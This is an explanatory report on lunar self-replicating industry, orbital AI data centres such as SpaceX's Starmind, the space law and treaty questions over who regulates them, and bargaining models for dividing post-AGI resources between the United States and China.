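Some raw materials are also scarce. Davidson and Hadshar doubt that shortages would stop growth on Earth, and point out that the human body is a capable machine built mostly from common elements such as carbon, oxygen and nitrogen. On the Moon, however, carbon and nitrogen each make up only about one part in ten thousand of the soil. Many asteroids have more carbon but take longer to reach.

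Waste heat is more a nuisance than a barrier to growth. A factory in space has no air or water around it to carry heat away, so it must radiate the heat into space, and a radiator at room temperature sheds at most about 460 watts per square metre. Shedding one megawatt therefore requires at least 2,200 square metres of radiator. Shedding 20 terawatts requires about 44,000 square kilometres, roughly the area of Denmark, which would easily fit on the Moon but take a great deal of metal.

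Night is a worse problem for a small seed, because most of the Moon is dark for about 14 days at a time. Supplying one megawatt through that period would take about 1,800 tonnes of good lithium batteries. To keep running, the seed would need a nuclear reactor or a site near the poles where the Sun rarely sets. Otherwise, it could shut down at night and take about twice as long to double.

Jaret Matthews, who runs the rover company Astrolab, told Gerut that lunar dust is jagged and electrically charged, so it wears down machinery and clings to solar panels. One side of a machine can be far below freezing while the other is hotter than boiling water. Robots can withstand these conditions for the length of a mission, but self-copying industry also needs them to spend much less time repairing themselves than building new ones.

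### Why leave Earth at all

Industry has far more room to grow on Earth than plans for lunar factories tend to suggest. Solar panels with 20% efficiency covering an area the size of the Sahara would produce more than 20 times the power humanity now uses. Davidson and Hadshar calculate that 5% of the sunlight reaching Earth could power 100 trillion robots, or about 12,000 per person, if each robot used as much energy as a human body.

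Solar panels produce more energy in space, more than five times as much as panels of the same size on the ground, according to SpaceX. But anyone who just wants energy can put five or six panels in a desert and avoid the launch. SpaceX also argues that electricity supply on Earth can't keep up with AI, noting that American generation was flat for about 15 years and has grown by less than 3% a year since 2023. Permit delays and equipment shortages explain much of the slow growth. Cheap robot labour should ease the shortages at about the same time as it makes lunar factories possible.

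If industry on Earth and the Moon doubled equally fast, the lunar seed would grow from one megawatt to only eight gigawatts in the 13 doublings it would take Earth's industry to use as much power as the planet receives in sunlight. So on purely economic grounds, large-scale expansion into space would probably come late.

Politics could lead space industry to expand sooner. People may refuse to live among endlessly multiplying factories, or a government may want an early position in space for military reasons. An economy that had already grown a thousandfold could also send a much larger seed of industrial equipment to space. In that case, space industry might stay negligible for years and then become large in only a few.

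### What SpaceX and governments are planning

SpaceX's founder, Elon Musk, spent most of the past two decades promising a city on Mars. In February 2026 he announced that the company had shifted its focus to a "self-growing city" on the Moon, which he thought possible in less than ten years, compared with more than 20 for Mars. The Space Review's *Musk's Moon mania* (2026) traces the change to orbital data centres and SpaceX's purchase of the AI company xAI. Musk wants to build satellites in lunar factories and launch them without rockets, using an electromagnetic launcher called a mass driver. The launcher makes physical sense because leaving the Moon takes about a twentieth of the energy needed to leave Earth.

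Musk's target for a lunar factory is 500 to 1,000 terawatts of satellites a year. At SpaceX's planned 100 kilowatts per tonne, they would weigh 5 to 10 billion tonnes, roughly three to five times the world's annual steel output. If chips and other imports made up 1% of that weight, SpaceX would have to ship 50 to 100 million tonnes a year, while Musk's eventual goal for Starship is 10 million. Chip output would have to be 500 to 1,000 times the long-term annual goal of Terafab, the chip-making project that SpaceX has begun with Tesla and Intel. A smaller lunar factory may still be possible, but meeting Musk's target would require a chip industry in space, which SpaceX has not explained how to build.

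Musk has given no firm date for the factories. He told investors in August that they would arrive "faster than you think", and in September he predicted that industry on the Moon and Mars would grow much faster than doubling every year until it reached natural limits (Rochefort, 2026, *Jusqu'à ce que l'on atteigne les limites naturelles*). He had already forecast that within about five years rockets would be launching as much AI computing each year as existed on Earth (Fortune, 2026).

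Musk's record is a reason to add years to all of these. Scientific American's *Elon Musk says SpaceX will prioritize a city on the moon* (2026) reports that in 2025 SpaceX was aiming to send five uncrewed Starships to Mars in 2026, after earlier dates had slipped. Ryan Westerdahl, a former SpaceX engineer, told Gerut that Musk is usually late by a few years. The delay may be longer in this case, since rockets are much better understood than factories that build factories.

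SpaceX is more cautious when it writes for investors. Its filing warns that industry in orbit and on the Moon relies on unproven technology and may never be commercially viable, according to Reuters' *SpaceX says unproven AI space data centers may not be commercially viable* (2026). Via Satellite's *SpaceX’s IPO Filing Gives First Look Into Company’s Financials* (2026) reports that trouble with Starship tops the list of risks. American law requires such warnings, and they protect the company from lawsuits, so they are weak evidence that its engineers expect to fail.

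Outside opinion is split. Robert Zubrin, a longtime advocate of settling Mars, called Musk's claim about a lunar city "nonsense" because the Moon lacks resources a city would need. He also doubts that computers in space can compete with those on Earth. According to The Space Review, the satellite factories may still be decades away. Jim Cantrell, who worked with Musk in SpaceX's early days, considers lunar manufacturing feasible but isn't sure he'll live to see it. Several of the most optimistic people in Gerut's article run space companies or sell shares in them.

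Governments have nearer and smaller goals. A White House order of December 2025 calls for Americans to land on the Moon by 2028 and begin a permanent outpost by 2030. NASA plans to complete a base with a nuclear reactor by 2032. China aims to land astronauts by 2030 and to have a basic research station, planned with Russia, by about 2035. These programmes could provide the power and landing sites that a seed factory needs, but neither includes an industry that copies itself. By Stanford's figures, the space economy grows by only about 7% a year, so it doubles about once a decade.

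### Which timings make early rules useful

If lunar industry doubled every three months, governments would need rules before the seed landed. The industry would pass humanity's present energy use of about 20 terawatts in six years, whereas the UN space committee took about nine years to agree on its voluntary 2019 guidelines. The industry would also look unimportant for the first three years. After 12 of its 24 doublings, it would produce about four gigawatts, as much as four large nuclear reactors.

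A one-year doubling time leaves about 12 years between those two points. That would give diplomats time to revise a poor rule after seeing the industry it applied to, so agreements made now would matter mainly as the starting point for those talks. If doubling takes five years and never speeds up, the argument for acting now mostly disappears, because 20 terawatts would be 120 years away, and the Outer Space Treaty is itself only 59 years old.

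The accelerating cases look more realistic than any of the constant ones. If the seed lands in 2035, space industry in these cases reaches 20 terawatts between about 2042 and 2065, within the likely lifetime of a treaty signed today. But 2035 is optimistic, because it requires that by then AI has largely automated physical work, Starship or a rival is cheap and reliable, and someone chooses to build on the Moon rather than in an empty desert on Earth. If the seed lands 20 years later, governments could reasonably wait for better information, provided they kept watching for the first factory that could build most of another factory.

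## AI data centres in orbit and whose law applies to them

Satellites that carry AI computers could become a large industry long before anyone builds a factory on the Moon, because rockets can deliver them complete from Earth. On 25 November 2026 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the agency that licenses civilian radio use, authorised SpaceX to launch up to one million such satellites. The decision matters for AI governance because a government that wants to monitor or limit the training of powerful models has to know which computers its laws apply to.

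### The Starmind authorisation

SpaceX calls the constellation Starmind. According to Smith (2026), in *FCC Approves Elon Musk’s One Million Orbital Data Centers*, the company must have one satellite in orbit by November 2033, 10% of the total by November 2035, 50% by November 2038 and the rest by November 2040. The last stage requires the fastest pace, with 500,000 satellites in two years, or nearly 700 a day. In all of 2025, SpaceX launched roughly 2,500 of its Starlink internet satellites, according to Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026). The FCC sets such deadlines to stop companies from holding unused frequencies that others want, so they are a poor guide to SpaceX's own plans. Open Magazine's *SpaceX-Nvidia Orbital AI Supercomputer* (2026) puts the first launch in late 2027.

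Most of the reported conditions concern radio. CircleID's *FCC Authorizes SpaceX’s Million-Satellite Orbital Data Center Constellation* explains that the satellites will communicate mainly by laser and may use two radio bands only for backup and emergency commands. SpaceX can't claim protection from other operators' interference, and it must stop any transmission that causes documented harm to their transmissions. The 15-year licence starts once the first satellite works. According to EconoTimes' *FCC Conditionally Approves SpaceX Plan* (2026), SpaceX asked for orbits 500 to 2,000 kilometres up, and the FCC approved 500 to 1,002. The FCC put off deciding whether SpaceX may dispose of some satellites without burning them up in the atmosphere.

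Rival operators Amazon Leo and Viasat objected to the plan. The American Astronomical Society also objected, as it expects serious damage to telescopes' view of the sky. The FCC answered that effects on astronomy and the environment are outside its jurisdiction.

Another objection came from the Secure World Foundation, which works on keeping space usable. In *To ODC or not to ODC*, the foundation's Shi and Christensen (2026) warn that safety limits written for single satellites don't control the total risk. If each of a million satellites only just met the limits they mention, about 10,000 would fail to leave orbit properly, 1,000 would suffer collisions, and falling debris could injure or kill about 100 people. Those numbers would recur with each new generation of satellites, roughly every five years. SpaceX may do far better than the limits, and a satellite that burns up completely endangers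 nobody on the ground, but per-satellite rules don't require either.

None of the reported conditions concerns what the computers do. The FCC has no general mandate over AI, and Shi and Christensen describe a gap in American law over who supervises new kinds of space activity. The Commerce Department proposed a certification scheme in March 2026, but it would be voluntary. Leaders of the House science committee have accused the FCC of exceeding its powers over space safety, but the House has not advanced a bill to give those powers to another agency. The United States therefore meets its treaty duty to authorise and supervise Starmind mainly through radio and launch licences.

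### What companies plan and what has flown

Shi and Christensen listed nine projects in May 2026:

| Project | Country | Planned satellites |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceX (Starmind) | United States | 1,000,000 |
| Starcloud | United States | 88,000 |
| Blue Origin (Project Sunrise) | United States | 51,600 |
| Cowboy Space (Stampede) | United States | 20,000 |
| ADA Space and Zhejiang Lab (Three-Body) | China | 2,800 |
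| Google and Planet (Project Suncatcher) | United States | 81 |
| Beijing Orbital Twilight Technology | China | 16 |
| TakeMe2Space | India | 6 |
| Space Compass | Japan | 3 or more |

American companies account for more than 99% of these satellites, and SpaceX alone for 86%. The planned number far exceeds the roughly 15,000 active satellites of all kinds that were in orbit when the list appeared.

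Much less has flown. Starcloud launched a 60-kilogram test satellite with one Nvidia H100 chip in 2025. China's Three-Body constellation has 12 satellites in orbit, which have run Alibaba's language model Qwen3. These satellites show that AI chips can work in space for a while, but companies train their largest models on tens of thousands of chips or more. Starmind is still in development. *The heart of Starmind* (Wall, 2026) reports that on 1 December 2026 NVIDIA announced a computing platform it designed with SpaceX for the Starmind satellites.

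Governments may have reasons to pay for orbital computing even if it costs more. NSDPI's *Evaluating Space Based Data Center Architectures* (2026), a University of Virginia paper, describes Three-Body as part of a broader Chinese military and intelligence strategy. It urges the United States to ask whether secure computing in orbit is feasible, not only whether it is cheaper.

### Sunlight, heat and dead chips

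The first engineering argument for putting data centres in orbit is that solar panels get more sunlight there. A satellite can follow the line between day and night so that the Sun almost never sets on it, and it therefore needs few batteries. Forethought estimates that a solar panel in such an orbit would generate three to five times as much electricity as it would at a good site on Earth, which is a little below SpaceX's figure.

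Nearly all of that energy ends up as heat, which the satellite has to radiate away. A flat panel that radiates from both sides gives off 2εσT⁴ watts per square metre, where T is its absolute temperature, σ is a physical constant (5.67 × 10⁻⁸) and ε measures how well its surface radiates. After subtracting the heat the panel absorbs from the Sun and Earth, Forethought calculates a net 633 watts per square metre at 20°C and 866 at 40°C. In its main estimates, radiators make up only 2–5% of a data centre's total cost, but nobody has flown such radiators at the necessary scale. Cooling would add more than $8 billion per gigawatt with the International Space Station's 1990s technology and launch at $250 per kilogram.

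Starmind's published design gives a rough check on the formula. *Starmind AI1* (Schock, 2026) reports 150 kilowatts of peak solar power and a radiator of 110 square metres. If both faces radiate, the radiator would have to run at about 73°C to shed all 150 kilowatts. Forethought thinks coolant can't go above 40–60°C without overheating the chips, and at 60°C the radiator would shed about 126 kilowatts. The design seems to leave little margin, but it could work if the average load stays somewhat below the peak.

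Radiation is manageable in low orbits. Google tested one of its AI chips in a proton beam and saw the first memory irregularities at 2,000 rad (a unit of absorbed radiation) and no permanent faults up to 15,000 rad. A shielded chip at 550 kilometres would absorb about 750 rad in five years. At 800 kilometres the dose rises to 1,000 to 2,000 rad a year, and Forethought expects even shielded chips at 800 to 1,000 kilometres to begin degrading within a year or two. The top of Starmind's approved altitude range is in that zone, so SpaceX would have to use more radiation-resistant chips there or replace its chips sooner.

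Nobody can currently replace a broken chip in orbit. Forethought assumes that 9% of chips fail each year, based on a large Meta cluster on the ground. At that rate, about 62% of the chips would still work after five years (0.91⁵), and the solar panels and radiators that served the other 38% would go to waste. Forethought adds 38% to the cost of everything except the chips to allow for this, but the true failure rate in orbit could be much higher or lower.

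Communication between satellites may be the biggest obstacle to training frontier models in orbit. Thousands of chips training one model have to exchange results at every step. Starcloud's planned Starcloud-3 satellites would each use 200 kilowatts and carry two lasers that send up to 25 gigabits a second over long distances, according to ISS Tracker's *Starcloud orders Starlink lasers for orbital data center network*. On the ground, a similar amount of computing would typically have hundreds of times as much bandwidth to the rest of its cluster. Google hopes to reach 1,000–2,000 gigabits a second per link by flying satellites within about a kilometre of each other.

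Answering users' questions, which engineers call inference, is much easier to do in orbit than training a model because each request can stay on one satellite. Forethought therefore expects orbital data centres to do inference first. Training methods that let groups of chips work separately for hundreds of steps would reduce the traffic between satellites, so this obstacle to training in orbit may not last.

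### What it would cost, and when

Forethought compared the five-year cost of one gigawatt of computing in six cases. The chips and other computer hardware cost $25.6 billion in each. With power, cooling and everything else, the total on the ground is between $36.8 billion and $42.5 billion. In orbit it is $48.2 billion if launch costs $250 per kilogram, $35 billion at $100 and $30.3 billion at $50. Launch now costs roughly $1,500 per kilogram by Forethought's estimate, so orbit becomes competitive only if SpaceX can reuse each Starship about ten times.

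The possible savings are modest. The cheapest case in orbit costs 18% less than the cheapest on the ground, and it assumes engineers can cut the weight of the hardware by about half. Speed may attract companies more than price, because connecting a new data centre to the grid can take five years in many parts of the United States.

In Forethought's slow case for the growth of orbital data centres, 18 Starships make 1,095 launches in 2031 and carry about four gigawatts of computing into orbit, while in its fast case up to 100 gigawatts are running by the end of 2030. The slow case implies only about 24 watts of computing for each kilogram launched, a quarter of SpaceX's target, so lighter satellites would greatly increase the capacity of each launch. American regulators currently allow 145 Starship launches a year, which Forethought thinks would carry about half a gigawatt.

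Forethought judges that orbit probably won't hold a meaningful share of AI computing before 2030 but could receive much or even most of the new capacity during the 2030s. That forecast assumes no transformative AI, which could speed up construction on Earth as well as in orbit.

### Why orbit is not a legal vacuum

No country owns orbit, but national laws can still apply there. Szondy (2026), in *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*, presents Starmind as a way to avoid the physical and regulatory limits on data centres on Earth. This is right about building permits, since a satellite has no local residents to object to it. An industry tracker cited by Forethought estimated that local resistance had blocked or delayed $98 billion of American data centre projects by mid-2025. Forethought also suggests that AI developers could exploit ambiguities about jurisdiction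 in space.

Lawyers who reject the "legal vacuum" view can point to several overlapping sources of law, which may place an orbital data centre under more legal systems than a data centre in Nevada. The state of registry keeps jurisdiction under Article VIII, much as a country does over its ships on the high seas. The developer's home country can regulate its own companies wherever they act, and under Article VI it is internationally responsible for what they do in space. Countries where the customers live can also set conditions. For example, the EU's data protection law covers companies that offer services to people in the EU, wherever the computers are.

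Even when a country has the authority to make rules for a spacecraft, many of its existing laws don't automatically apply in orbit. US patent law, for example, generally covers only what happens within the United States, so Congress passed a separate provision in 1990 to treat the use of an invention on a spacecraft under American jurisdiction as use in the country. The provision excludes spacecraft on a foreign register unless the other country has agreed to include them. A government that wants its AI law to cover satellites may need to say so in the law.

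Rules tied to location cause a different problem. Russia requires companies to keep Russian citizens' personal data in databases on Russian territory. A satellite isn't Russian territory, even if Russia registered it and it is passing over Moscow, so storing the data on one would probably break the rule. A company that moved to orbit to escape such laws could therefore violate them. Other laws restrict sending data to foreign countries, and regulators would have to decide whether sending data to a satellite counts or whether only the location of its ground station matters.

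### Flags of convenience in space

If the registering country has so much power over a satellite, an operator might look for a lenient country. Shipowners have done this for about a century. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands together register more than 40% of the world's merchant tonnage, though most of the owners are based elsewhere. The law of the sea requires a "genuine link" between a ship and its flag but has no clear test for one.

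Space law is somewhat stricter. Under the Registration Convention of 1975, only a "launching state" may register a satellite, meaning a country that launches it, procures the launch, or provides the territory or facility. If several countries qualify, they choose which of them will register it. A government with no connection to a launch therefore can't register the satellite for a fee. But it isn't clear how much a country has to do to "procure" a launch, and a company might argue that setting up a local subsidiary to buy the launch is enough. And when a satellite is sold in orbit, the buyer's country may not be a launching state, so the country that registered the satellite keeps jurisdiction even though somebody else controls it.

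Companies and small countries have already tried something similar with radio rights. Around 1990 Tonga claimed 16 positions in high orbit, obtained fewer than ten and leased them to foreign operators. In 2021 Rwanda filed for more than 300,000 satellites for a venture led by the American entrepreneur Greg Wyler. These filings covered frequencies and orbits and are separate from the registry under the Outer Space Treaty, but they show that operators will look for a country whose terms suit them.

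Launching abroad doesn't free a company from its home country's laws. In January 2018 the American start-up Swarm launched four small satellites on an Indian rocket after the FCC had refused permission. The FCC made it pay $900,000.

Governments now supervise satellites largely through radio licences, and lasers could weaken this control. Shi and Christensen point out that licensing doesn't fully cover systems that rely on lasers. Starmind still needed the FCC's approval because it has backup radios. The FCC would have less to license if a constellation were registered abroad and sent its data through another operator's laser network.

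One proposal, the "digital flag state", would extend the duties of a ship's flag state to computing. The country that registers a satellite would be responsible for the data and AI models on it as well as for the spacecraft. It would have to know who was using the chips, apply its own rules to their use, and answer to other governments if it failed. The proposal builds on jurisdiction that Article VIII already grants, and it would let foreign governments take their complaints to a single country.

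Registering satellites has the same weakness as registering ships, because a country that earns fees from its register has little reason to upset its customers. At sea, other governments partly make up for this by inspecting foreign ships in their ports and detaining unsafe ones. A satellite never comes into port, so the nearest equivalents are the launch site, where officials can check it before it leaves, and the ground stations and laser networks that carry its data afterwards.

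For now, these belong largely to the United States and China. Forethought thinks Starship's closest competitors are three to five years behind, and even Starcloud, a rival of SpaceX, has ordered Starlink lasers. Registering in a lenient country would therefore do little for most operators if the US government objected. This also gives SpaceX unusual power, because it would control the rockets and much of the network while running its own frontier AI lab.

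### Inspecting and seizing a satellite

The Outer Space Treaty lets countries visit each other's installations on the Moon, on a reciprocal basis and with advance notice, but it gives no such right for satellites in orbit. Boarding or removing another country's satellite without permission would violate that country's jurisdiction, and the technology to do this to thousands of satellites doesn't exist.

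Courts would have to enforce their orders through people and property on the ground. A judge can order a company to hand over records or switch off a satellite, and can freeze its bank accounts if it refuses. This works well against an operator with offices and customers in the court's country, but badly against one whose staff, encryption keys and ground stations are all abroad.

Securing orbital data centres against theft could make them harder to inspect. Forethought suggests that a developer could launch satellites without a model on board, train it in orbit and never send its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) back to Earth. This would protect the weights from thieves, but police with a search warrant would have nothing on the ground to copy. A hostile government could still destroy the satellites, which are easier to see and hit than a guarded building. A government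 that fears what a rival is training may be more tempted to attack if it cannot inspect the satellites.

Counting computers could be easier in orbit than on Earth. Starmind satellites would measure 70 to 75 metres, so tracking stations could easily detect them. The size of the solar panels limits how much power the chips can use, and infrared sensors should be able to estimate how much heat they give off. But these observations would not show whether the chips are training a new model or answering users' questions.

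### A US developer with foreign satellites

A Californian AI company with revenue above $500 million could rent 100 satellites from an owner in a small country that has registered the satellites and has a space law but no AI law. If each satellite carried 72 chips, like the NVIDIA system planned for Starmind, and each chip performed 5 × 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, the 7,200 chips would together perform 3.6 × 10¹⁹ operations a second. If the links between satellites were fast enough, a training run would take about 32 days to pass 10²⁶ operations, the threshold above which California's SB 53 treats a model as a frontier model.

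SB 53 applies to whoever trains the model, and its threshold doesn't depend on where the chips are. Even if the data centre were on a foreign register, the company would still have to publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers and report critical safety incidents to California within 15 days.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also regulates the developer and requires incident reports within 72 hours, but it covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. If the company trained its model in orbit under the direction of staff in California and used it only internally, it might escape the law. The law would apply if the company sold the model to New Yorkers.

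The small country's law applies to the satellites in orbit. Its government licenses them, sets rules on debris and could decide which uses of the chips to allow. If SpaceX launched the satellites from Florida, the United States would also be a launching state and could be liable for damage they caused, even though the small country had registered them. US export controls on advanced chips might apply too, though less straightforwardly than on the ground. US regulations don't count a launch into space as an export in itself, but transferring control of a spacecraft to a foreign owner can count as an export.

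A Californian regulator investigating an accident could demand records from the company in the usual way. If the records existed only on the satellites and the owner refused to release them, the regulator would have to ask the small country for help. The flag would matter much more if the company also moved there, hired its staff locally and gave up its American customers. But that move would let it escape most American AI law even with an ordinary data centre. Orbit would add protection against a police raid, or if the host government later changed its mind, because officers could enter a building on the ground but could not reach the satellites.

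### What a treaty on ground-based chips would miss

Some proposals for an international agreement on AI rely on governments declaring their large data centres and letting inspectors count the chips inside. If the agreement covered only sites on the ground, the 7,200 chips in this example would no longer be counted after launch. Inspectors also couldn't find them by looking for new power lines, gas turbines or cooling plants. If the parties later agreed to stop a training run, nobody could cut the data centre's electricity from outside.

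Drafters could solve the counting problem fairly easily by requiring chips to be tracked from the factory and checked again before launch. Verifying how the chips were used afterwards would be harder. An operator could declare a constellation for inference and later use it for training, perhaps after improving its software. Inspectors who suspect cheating at a data centre on the ground can return with new equipment, but any monitoring device in a satellite would have to be there from the start, and nobody could repair it if it failed.

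A treaty signed soon would lose little by ignoring orbit for its first few years, because Forethought expects little computing there before 2030. But a million Starmind satellites, at 150 kilowatts each, would have a peak capacity of 150 gigawatts. For comparison, Forethought cites forecasts that the world will build about 100 gigawatts of data centres on the ground by 2030. A treaty meant to last into the late 2030s would need to cover satellites from the start, or its members would have to renegotiate it just as SpaceX and its rivals were launching them in large numbers.

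## The case for agreeing before anyone knows who will lead

Nobody knows who will own the first self-replicating lunar factory, or whether the country now ahead in AI will still be ahead when it is built. Some advocates of early rules see this as an opportunity for the parties to agree on how to use or divide future resources before they know how the AI transition will turn out. Each party might end up the loser, so each has a selfish reason to make sure the loser gets something.

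### Two imagined veils and a real one

The argument is based on an idea from moral philosophy. In the 1950s the economist John Harsanyi asked which society someone would choose if they had an equal chance of being anyone in it. He concluded that they would choose the one with the highest average well-being. In 1971 the philosopher John Rawls gave the name "veil of ignorance" to a similar thought experiment, in which people agree on rules without knowing what position they will occupy under them. Rawls's parties don't know the odds either, so he thought they would choose the rules that are best for the worst-off. Suppose half the people in one society have a well-being of 10 and half have 4, while everyone in another has 6. Harsanyi's chooser would pick the unequal society because its average is 7, while Rawls's parties would pick the equal one because nobody in it has less than 6.

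The veil of ignorance is usually only a thought experiment, because real people can't forget who they are. In RAND's *Outer Space and the Veil of Ignorance* (2022), the social scientists Douglas Ligor and Luke Matthews argue that space is an exception because much of the ignorance there is real. They compare it to two baseball teams, who can easily agree before a game whether a ball that strikes the foul pole counts as a home run, but not after a batter has hit one.

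Ligor and Matthews's main examples are debris and mining. Countries won't agree to pay for cleaning up orbit in proportion to the debris they have already made, because they know who would pay most. Ligor and Matthews thought countries might accept a charge on future debris, since in 2022 nobody knew who would produce it. Few asteroids near Earth hold valuable minerals, so mining will probably have only a few winners, and nobody knows who they will be. Ligor and Matthews suggest that miners share their profits with developing countries after deducting their costs. In return, miners would get limited rights to a site, predictable costs and protection from accusations of illegal appropriation. A body like the International Seabed Authority, which licenses deep-sea mining in international waters, could run the scheme. Ligor and Matthews think it will be too late to agree once a company has set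 up a mine on an asteroid.

They also credit the drafters of the Outer Space Treaty with working behind a real veil. The treaty told states to avoid contaminating other worlds long before anyone knew which worlds might support life. In 2017 NASA destroyed its Cassini probe at Saturn partly to protect Enceladus, a moon with a warm salty ocean. (Ligor and Matthews call this the first compliance with the rule, but NASA had done the same with its Galileo probe at Jupiter in 2003.)

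Governments know more about their prospects in space than the parties behind Rawls's veil would. Nepal knows it won't be the first country to mine an asteroid, while the United States knows it might be. When Rawls later applied the veil to relations between peoples, it hid the size of their territory and population and their relative strength, which are the facts governments know best about themselves. His parties can't use their bargaining power because they don't know whether they have any, so the set-up guarantees a kind of fairness. Real uncertainty doesn't guarantee this, because a bargain that two unsure parties both prefer to a contest may still favour the stronger of them and ignore everyone else.

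### A sure half against an even chance of everything

MacAskill and Moorhouse argued in a 2025 paper for Forethought that, before superintelligence, a self-interested great power should prefer a guaranteed 20% of future power and resources to a 20% chance of all of them. Moorhouse modeled such a bargain in Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026).

In the model, the United States and China each hold 10 units of resources. Without a deal, one will gain a decisive strategic advantage and end up with 10,000 units, and the other will fall to 1. Each has a 50% chance of winning, and they agree on those odds. Moorhouse assumes governments care about the order of magnitude of what they control, so the utility of r units is log₁₀(r). A rise from 10 units to 100 is then worth as much as a rise from 1,000 to 10,000.

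With logarithmic utility, winning 10,000 units has a utility of 4, and losing, which leaves 1 unit, has a utility of 0. At even odds, the contest has an expected utility of 2, the same as a certain 100 units. An even split would give each side 5,000 units, fifty times as much. Any division that gives each side more than 100 units is better for both than the contest, so they have 9,800 units of gain to bargain over.

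If the United States instead has a chance p of winning, the gamble is worth 10⁴ᵖ units to it and 10⁴⁽¹⁻ᵖ⁾ to China. The United States accepts an even split if 10⁴ᵖ is at most 5,000, which means p is at most log₁₀(5,000)/4, or about 0.925. By symmetry, China accepts if p is at least 0.075, so both agree to an even split when p is between about 8% and 92%. Outside that range, they can still reach a deal, but it has to favor the likely winner. At 99%, the United States would demand at least 91% of everything, and China would settle for as little as 0.01%.

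Even a country with a nine-in-ten chance of winning should settle for half, because logarithmic utility makes defeat far worse than sharing. Going from 10,000 units to 5,000 lowers utility by only 0.3, while going from 5,000 to 1 lowers it by 3.7.

### When the sure half stops looking good

The table changes one part of the model at a time. Economists measure dislike of risk with an index that is 0 for someone who cares only about the expected amount, 0.5 for square-root utility and 1 for logarithmic utility.

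| Assumptions | Certain units worth as much as a 50% gamble | Odds at which both accept 5,000 each |
|---|---|---|
| Moorhouse's model (index 1) | 100 | 8–92% |
| More dislike of risk (index 1.4) | 5 | 1–99% |
| Square-root utility (index 0.5) | 2,550 | 30–70% |
| Linear utility (index 0) | 5,000.5 | None |
| Index 1, but the loser keeps its 10 units | 316 | 10–90% |
| Index 1, but the winner gets 9,000 and the loser 1,000 | 3,000 | 27–73% |

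With linear utility, the gain disappears. The gamble is worth half of 10,000 plus half of 1, or 5,000.5 units, which is slightly more than an even split only because the loser's single unit comes on top of the winner's 10,000. The case for insurance depends heavily on how much governments dislike risk, and nobody has measured that for the division of a solar system. Forethought cites US federal guidance that uses an index of 1.4, but that figure describes how people value their own income.

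There is a serious argument that the value of space is closer to linear. *Contra AI 2040 on Permanent Inequality*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, points out that people soon tire of larger mansions but may not tire of more years of life. A thousand galaxies could power about a thousand times as many years of life as one. A government or movement that wanted to fill the universe with happy people would therefore see 10,000 units as twice as good as 5,000, while a government that mainly feared being at its rival's mercy would see little difference between the two. Most governments today are probably closer to the second kind, since few plan even a century ahead.

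Some governments may care more about being first than about how much they have. The Stimson Center's *Beyond the Space Race* quotes Scott Pace, who ran the US National Space Council under Donald Trump, denying that outer space is a global commons. The paper argues that American AI policy reflects the same zero-sum thinking. If a government values winning at 1, a tie at 0.5 and losing at 0, a tie is worth the same to it as a 50% chance of winning, so it will refuse a tie if it has a 51% chance of winning. A deal helps such rivals only if they dislike losing more than they enjoy winning.

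If only one of the two governments dislikes risk, they can still make a deal, but the other government gets better terms. Suppose the odds are even and the United States has linear utility while China's is logarithmic. The United States will want at least 5,000.5 units, and China will accept anything above 100. Each government therefore has a reason to pretend that it isn't afraid of losing.

The gain from agreeing also depends on how the loser fares. Letting the loser keep its original 10 units barely changes the result. Even a one-in-three chance that nobody wins and each side ends up with 5,000 units raises the value of the gamble only to 368. The gain shrinks much more if cheap AI and robots would make the loser rich anyway. In the last row of the table, the loser ends up a hundred times richer than it is today, and a side with a 75% chance of winning turns down an even split.

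A far smaller promise would bring much of the benefit of an even split. If the winner guaranteed the loser just 1% of the total, each side would face a 50-50 gamble between 9,900 units and 100, which is worth as much as 995 units for certain. That is ten times as much as before, and it achieves almost 60% of the utility gain from an even split. A promise to respect the loser's sovereignty and leave it a small share of the solar system might therefore achieve more than its size suggests, and the winner would have less reason to break it than a promise to split evenly.

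### Rivals who both expect to win

Moorhouse assumes that both sides agree on the odds, but real rivals may each expect to win. Under logarithmic utility, they could be very overconfident and still accept an even split. If both put their own chance at 90%, for example, each values the gamble at 3,981 units and would rather take the 5,000 from an even split. With square-root utility, they would reject an even split once both put their chances above about 70%, and with linear utility any overconfidence rules out a deal.

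Secrecy adds to the problem. *Freeing Thucydides*, a 2026 post about AI and conflict between great powers, draws on the political scientist James Fearon's argument that states go to war partly because they conceal and misrepresent the facts they would need to reach a settlement. Countries may likewise hide AI breakthroughs or hint at ones they haven't made. And a government that doesn't expect transformative AI will see no reason to make an agreement that protects it if it loses the race to build it.

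### Why waiting costs something

Moorhouse argues for acting early because the gain from an agreement shrinks, on average, as news arrives about who will win. If one side has probability p of winning, the gain is S(p) = 10,000 − 10⁴ᵖ − 10⁴⁽¹⁻ᵖ⁾. It is 9,800 units at even odds, 6,016 when one side has a 90% chance, 3,688 at 95% and 879 at 99%. Rational parties can't expect news to move the odds in a particular direction, because they would already have allowed for it. But the graph of S curves downwards everywhere, so a move towards even odds adds less to the gain than an equal move away from them removes. Suppose the United States has a 90% chance of winning, and next year's news will change that to either 81% or 99%, with equal probability. The gain will then be either 8,256 or 879, an average of 4,568, compared with 6,016 today.

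If the parties wait, they still have 10,000 units to divide, but they lose the chance to insure themselves against bad news next year. The gain from a deal falls because the leader's alternative to one improves. If they always divided the gain equally, a deal today would give the United States 6,989 units and China 3,011. A deal next year would give the United States either 5,866 or 9,560, a gamble worth as much to it as a certain 7,488, and China either 4,134 or 440, worth as much as a certain 1,350. On those terms the leader would prefer to wait and its rival would prefer to sign now. But 7,488 and 1,350 add up to only 8,838, so a deal today that gave the United States 8,000 and China 2,000 would be better for both than waiting. Moorhouse also concludes, more generally, that whatever the odds, the trailing side can offer enough to make an early deal worthwhile for the leader.

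Besides insurance, rivals have another reason to settle, which is to avoid the cost of fighting. *Freeing Thucydides* explains that even a country almost certain to win a war would usually prefer a settlement that reflects its strength. If a conflict would destroy 2,000 of the 10,000 units, two rivals with linear utility could gain about 2,000 between them by settling, whether the odds were 50% or 99%. News about who was likely to win would change the terms of the deal but not the total gain. The first-mover argument concerns a leader that could take everything without a fight, and such a leader would not have this reason to settle.

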